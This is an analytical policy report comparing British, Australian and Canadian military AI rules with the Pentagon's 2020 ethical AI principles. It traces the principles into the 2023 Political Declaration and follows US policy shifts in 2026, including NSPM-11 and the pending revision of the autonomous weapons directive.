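The withdrawal rule partly makes up for the missing "governable" principle, but it places a duty on staff, whereas the Pentagon wanted the ability to disengage built into the system.

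JSP 936 also bases British policy on "meaningful human control", even though Washington rejects the phrase. The difference in wording need not lead to different decisions about particular weapons, because Britain accepts that control can consist of setting a system's limits in advance. It gives the example of a ship whose defences must fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

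When British forces use AI developed abroad, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The rules make no exception for allies, so an American system's compliance with the DoD principles would not be enough. The Ministry of Defence calls its principles "closely aligned" with NATO's, and said in November 2024 that NATO's review board was still developing its certification standard. A finished standard might have made some of this checking unnecessary.

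The cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. The ministry has since made some progress in following them. Every major organisation within it has appointed a responsible officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

### Australia

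Australia began with practical tools. In 2020, after a single workshop with experts from government, industry and universities, its defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. It organises the subject into five "facets": responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It did not propose these as principles for the department to adopt, and it was not government policy.

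Three of the facets resemble DoD principles, but two of the Method's ideas came from elsewhere. The Method gives law its own heading, which it describes as having "no equivalent" in the other ethical frameworks it compares. It also takes "contestability" from Australia's civilian AI principles. Under this principle, people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or results. In a defence ministry, this could apply to software that recommends promotions.

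The Method came with a checklist, a risk matrix and, for the riskiest projects, a plan in which the contractor shows how it will handle legal and ethical problems. Stanley-Lockman considered the plan among the most concrete practices that any US ally had developed. One small Australian company used the Method while building software that identifies hospitals and other sites that forces must not attack.

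Official policy came later, with the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). It requires obeying the law, following five principles and applying controls in proportion to the risk. The principles do not include contestability. The table compares them with Britain's and the Pentagon's.

| DoD principle | UK, 2022 | Australia, 2026 |
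|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility: humans are accountable for "outcomes" | Accountable: staff exercise "informed judgement and care"; an identifiable official answers for outcomes |
| Equitable | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Traceable | Understanding | Explainable: the link between inputs and outputs must be "traceable" |
| Reliable | Reliability: "reliable, robust and secure" | Reliable and secure, "against well-defined use cases" |
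| Governable | None | None |
| (none) | Human-centricity | Human-centric |

The Australian list matches the British one principle for principle, and one principle has the same title in both. The Australian Department of Defence does not mention the British principles, but its drafters had very probably read them.

The wording of Australia's first principle also resembles the Pentagon's. Australia says that "Defence personnel must exercise informed judgement and care", and the Pentagon says that "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO uses "judgment and care" too, but not in a sentence about what personnel must do, so Australia's version is closer to the Pentagon's. The wording is distinctive enough that it very probably comes from the American text, possibly through another document.

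Australia's defence department says that its principles are "informed by and aligned with" two civilian policies, the government's 2024 rules on its own use of AI and the 2019 national AI ethics framework. It also uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. The department says its policy implements the 2023 Political Declaration and texts from the first two REAIM summits. The policy does not name the DoD principles or any other US-led document besides the Declaration.

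### Canada

Canada's defence department must follow a government-wide directive on automated decisions and assess the impact of algorithms. These civilian rules have no close American counterpart. The department has already failed to protect privacy adequately when using AI to try to make its workforce more diverse. Stanley-Lockman saw the civilian rules as a real difference from the United States, where there was much less civilian digital law when the Pentagon wrote its principles.

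In 2021 Canada had no public defence AI strategy, but it had a framework for spotting ethical problems in new military technology. The framework included questions about trust, privacy and what adversaries might do. It contained little advice on what to do about any problems found.

Canada's Department of National Defence (2024) has since published a strategy covering "AI and automated decision systems", a phrase that echoes the civilian directive. In the chapter *Strategic Alignment*, the department says the strategy follows the government's general policies on digital technology and AI. In *Line of Effort 3*, on ethics and safety, it names the NATO principles as an example of the standards it wants to develop with allies and build into its own work. The strategy therefore has a documented link to NATO and an indirect link to the Pentagon through NATO's wording.

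Canada's strategy follows the United States more openly on organisation. Canada planned a centre for military AI and noted that the American, British and Australian forces already had one. Griffiths (2024) called this "better late than never" in a commentary on the strategy.

### Why the Pentagon's list did not spread intact

Allied ministries tend to cite texts that their own governments have agreed to, such as NATO's principles or the Political Declaration, which ministers can defend more easily than another country's internal policy. Counting references to the DoD principles would understate American influence, because NATO's text reuses much of their wording.

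The British and Australian lists omit "governable", which suggests that the Pentagon's influence on them was limited. Governability was the Pentagon's most distinctively military principle and the one that applied most obviously to weapons. A ministry that had started from the Pentagon's list would probably have kept it, as NATO did. Britain and Australia more likely started with civilian frameworks and their own experts, and used American phrases where convenient.

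Domestic politics probably mattered too. Britain wanted public consent for military AI, and Australia wanted public trust. Both already had civilian bodies or policies that addressed those concerns, whereas the Pentagon wrote its principles for its own personnel.

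## What did the 2023 Political Declaration take from the principles, and does Washington still back it?

The Political Declaration repeats most of the DoD principles, in places almost word for word. The United States launched it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI, and issued a revised version that November. The declaration is not legally binding. Washington does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but in 2025 it voted against two UN resolutions on military AI. In 2026 it declined to sign a new summit declaration and ordered an update of its own rules on autonomous weapons.

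### What the Declaration took from the Pentagon

Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said the Declaration "builds on" the department's ethical AI principles and its policies on autonomous weapons, according to Vergun in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks credit the Declaration to officials at the Defense and State departments, along with allies and partners. Steene helped develop the Declaration's text.

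The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. The table matches them with the DoD principles.

| DoD principle | Matching text in the revised Declaration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Relevant personnel "exercise appropriate care" | "Judgments" appear in a separate measure on training; accountability appears only in the preamble |
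| Equitable | "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" | "Proactive" replaces "deliberate" |
| Traceable | "methodologies, data sources, design procedures, and documentation" that defence personnel can audit | Almost none |
| Reliable | "explicit, well-defined uses"; testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" across "entire life-cycles" | Testing must be "rigorous"; adds monitoring of systems that keep learning |
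| Governable | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences"; disengaging or deactivating systems | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |

The Declaration's measure on testing uses the word "effectiveness", which suggests that the wording came from the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, or from a text based on them. The earlier draft of the principles had "robustness" instead.

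Other measures have different sources. Under one, states should take steps, such as the legal reviews that the Pentagon already required for weapons, to keep their use of AI within international law. Under another, senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", including weapons. This resembles Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had reissued three weeks before the launch. Breaking Defense reported that the new version included a flowchart of go/no-go decisions for officials and a working group to oversee the process.

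The phrase "appropriate care" probably comes from the directive too. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* summarises the directive as requiring people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to act "with appropriate care". It also lists a requirement that any AI in these weapons be consistent with the DoD principles, so the 2023 directive made the principles part of the weapons approval process.

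### What changed between the two versions

The February version had 12 practices, according to *Responsible use of AI in the military?*, a TNN Support news report from the launch. One asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version omits this clause, possibly because most of the governments Washington hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons.

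The revised text also dropped the passage on exports, though it still commits endorsing states to further talks. In February the State Department wanted those states to discuss how to apply the practices to "their exports of military AI capabilities", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. For allies that buy American weapons, losing the export passage was probably a bigger loss than losing the nuclear clause.

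The revision also weakened the shutdown provision. The February text asked states to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is the Pentagon's own wording. The November text asked only for "appropriate safeguards", with deactivation as an example. NATO had made much the same change to the Pentagon's principle in 2021 and had also used the word "proactive" for steps against bias, so the revised Declaration probably draws on NATO's text as well as the Pentagon's. Allied officials had helped with the revision, and several of them would have known NATO's wording.

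### Who endorsed it, and whether it matters

According to the Lieber Institute, Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. That total seems to include the United States, since some reports counted 31 countries. Later that month the State Department said 45 foreign governments had joined the United States, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. Vergun soon gave the total as 47.

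By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first plenary meeting that month. The endorsing states planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

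China and Russia did not endorse the declaration. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that they may have objected to its American authorship more than to its content. That is plausible, because little in the text would stop a state from doing what it already planned. Israel and Ukraine, both at war and using AI, were also missing from the first list of endorsers.

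The obvious criticism is that the Declaration is too vague to enforce. Six of its ten measures rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides for itself what that means. The text bans no weapons, sets no deadlines and provides for no inspectors, so a state that ignored it would face embarrassment at most. Endorsers do promise to publish "appropriate" information about how they carry out the measures, but each government also decides what information that covers.

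Steene and Jenks present the Declaration as the "beginning of a process" that should lead to strong international norms. On this view, its loose wording is useful because states with different laws and weapons can join and then work out the details together. The Pentagon says the Declaration also covers intelligence, recruitment and payroll, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not.

Australia's 2026 policy is some evidence for this view, since its defence department says the policy implements the Declaration. But a government has to organise the meetings and press others to take part. Washington had taken on that job, so the Declaration depended heavily on continued American interest.

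### The Pentagon's new idea of responsible AI

The Pentagon published a new AI strategy in January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon had previously used "responsible AI" for its work on the 2020 principles, but in the new strategy it used the phrase for models without ideological tuning or supplier restrictions on lawful military uses.

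The strategy required suppliers to let the department put their models to "any lawful use". In February and March the Pentagon acted against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's moves "unprecedented coercive actions".

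"Any lawful use" does not by itself contradict the DoD principles. It limits what a supplier can forbid, and the department could still hold itself to a higher standard than the law. However, the 2020 principles supplemented existing law, while the new strategy emphasized only lawfulness. The Arms Control Association read the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

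### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a wider memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and its associated guidance. Trump accused earlier administrations of slowing adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and of becoming dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

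The memorandum nevertheless keeps some of what the DoD principles require:

- **Reliability.** AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test and validate them.
- **Control.** Agencies must be able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This overlaps with "governable", although the memorandum does not specifically require a means of switching a system off.
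- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible, but the sentence refers to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not deal with responsibility for a strike.

The memorandum preserves less of the "equitable" and "traceable" principles. Agencies must not build "ideological bias" into AI, but this rule would not obviously cover a system that makes biased promotion decisions. The memorandum also does not require staff to understand how a system was built or to be able to audit its data.

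In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That criticism seems too harsh on testing, for which the memorandum orders common methods within 120 days, but fairer on the use of force, which it covers only briefly.

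Trump mentioned allies only once, when he told the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing with them American analysis of threats from foreign AI. He did not mention the Political Declaration, NATO's principles or any other shared standard for responsible use.

### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The Pentagon does not appear to have formally withdrawn the DoD principles. NSPM-11 does not name them, and it replaced a 2024 presidential memorandum, not the Pentagon's own policy. Trump's first administration adopted the principles, which may have made them less of a target than Biden's policies.

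The principles also survive in Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 version requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with them. In August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, an official list from the renamed Department of War, still gave January 2023 as the directive's date.

This could change soon. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026. Trump also ordered agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with the memorandum, so the department could drop or rewrite the principles without a separate White House decision.

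More updates to the directive will follow this one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11 requires a review every year, which gives the directive its first fixed review cycle. Allies that want to know what rules an American weapon follows will have to keep checking.

A revision could be useful even to people who like the current rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The directive's example of such a group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. If an operator sends a drone swarm after that formation but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks nearby, or who would be responsible if they attacked the wrong vehicles.

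Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could pose to American troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to care about reliability, but he wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human decisions on the use of force.

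A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would do some of this. NOTUS reported in June that it would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. The draft did not define that judgment more precisely than the directive does.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited the directive in support. But the directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, subject to conditions. The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for attack, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

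The Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous and robotic systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The REAIM summits ran alongside the Declaration. The Netherlands hosted the first, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024, where the United States endorsed the final text. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration at the time. Neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

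Geopolitechs relays a Beijing Daily reporter's explanation that Washington feared binding rules would slow it down and make it lose its lead. A Chinese newspaper has reasons to portray American motives unfavorably, and the explanation only partly fits the event because the A Coruña text was not binding. But it does match the administration's own emphasis on speed.

Washington's absence only partly explains the low number of signatures. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use* reports that delegates told Reuters some countries were hesitant to sign because of tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about the future of that relationship.

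The United States had already opposed wider agreements at the UN. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Washington voted against two resolutions on military AI in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025. The full Assembly adopted the general one by 167 votes to 5. The other, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems, passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Britain and France also voted against it, so that vote separated NATO's three nuclear powers from much of the world rather than dividing Washington from Europe.

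None of this cancels the American endorsement of the Political Declaration, since a government can support one non-binding text and reject another. But endorsers promised to promote the Declaration's measures in other international forums. Washington does not appear to have publicly reaffirmed that promise since it changed course, and its recent record suggests little interest in keeping it.

### What allies had assumed

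The Estonian think tank ICDS argues that Europeans had expected American policy to stay within the principles the two sides shared, and the weapons they bought from the United States to keep complying with them. In ICDS's view, competition with China then led Washington to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. ICDS contrasts the American pursuit of speed with a European preference for bringing AI into service in a safe, transparent and accountable way.

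American officials answer that delay is dangerous too. Trump argued in NSPM-11 that rivals were already using AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and that better AI could make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum also cites "surging demand" for AI within the national security agencies. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months, and that any debate had to consider what adversaries were doing.

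This is a serious argument, especially for countries that rely on American forces to deter Russia. But it supports faster testing and purchasing more than it supports dropping the principles, because fielding an unreliable weapon sooner does not help. NSPM-11 partly reflects this point, since it calls for reliable and controllable systems, so ICDS may somewhat overstate how far Washington has moved.

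ICDS's point about weapons purchases is harder to answer. A European ministry could once treat the DoD principles as some assurance about how the Pentagon had developed and tested a system. It now has less reason to do so, and the Declaration no longer commits its endorsers to discuss exports. Britain has partly protected itself by requiring its own officers to check foreign AI against British policy. But these checks require test results and design records, which an American supplier or the Pentagon may not want to share.
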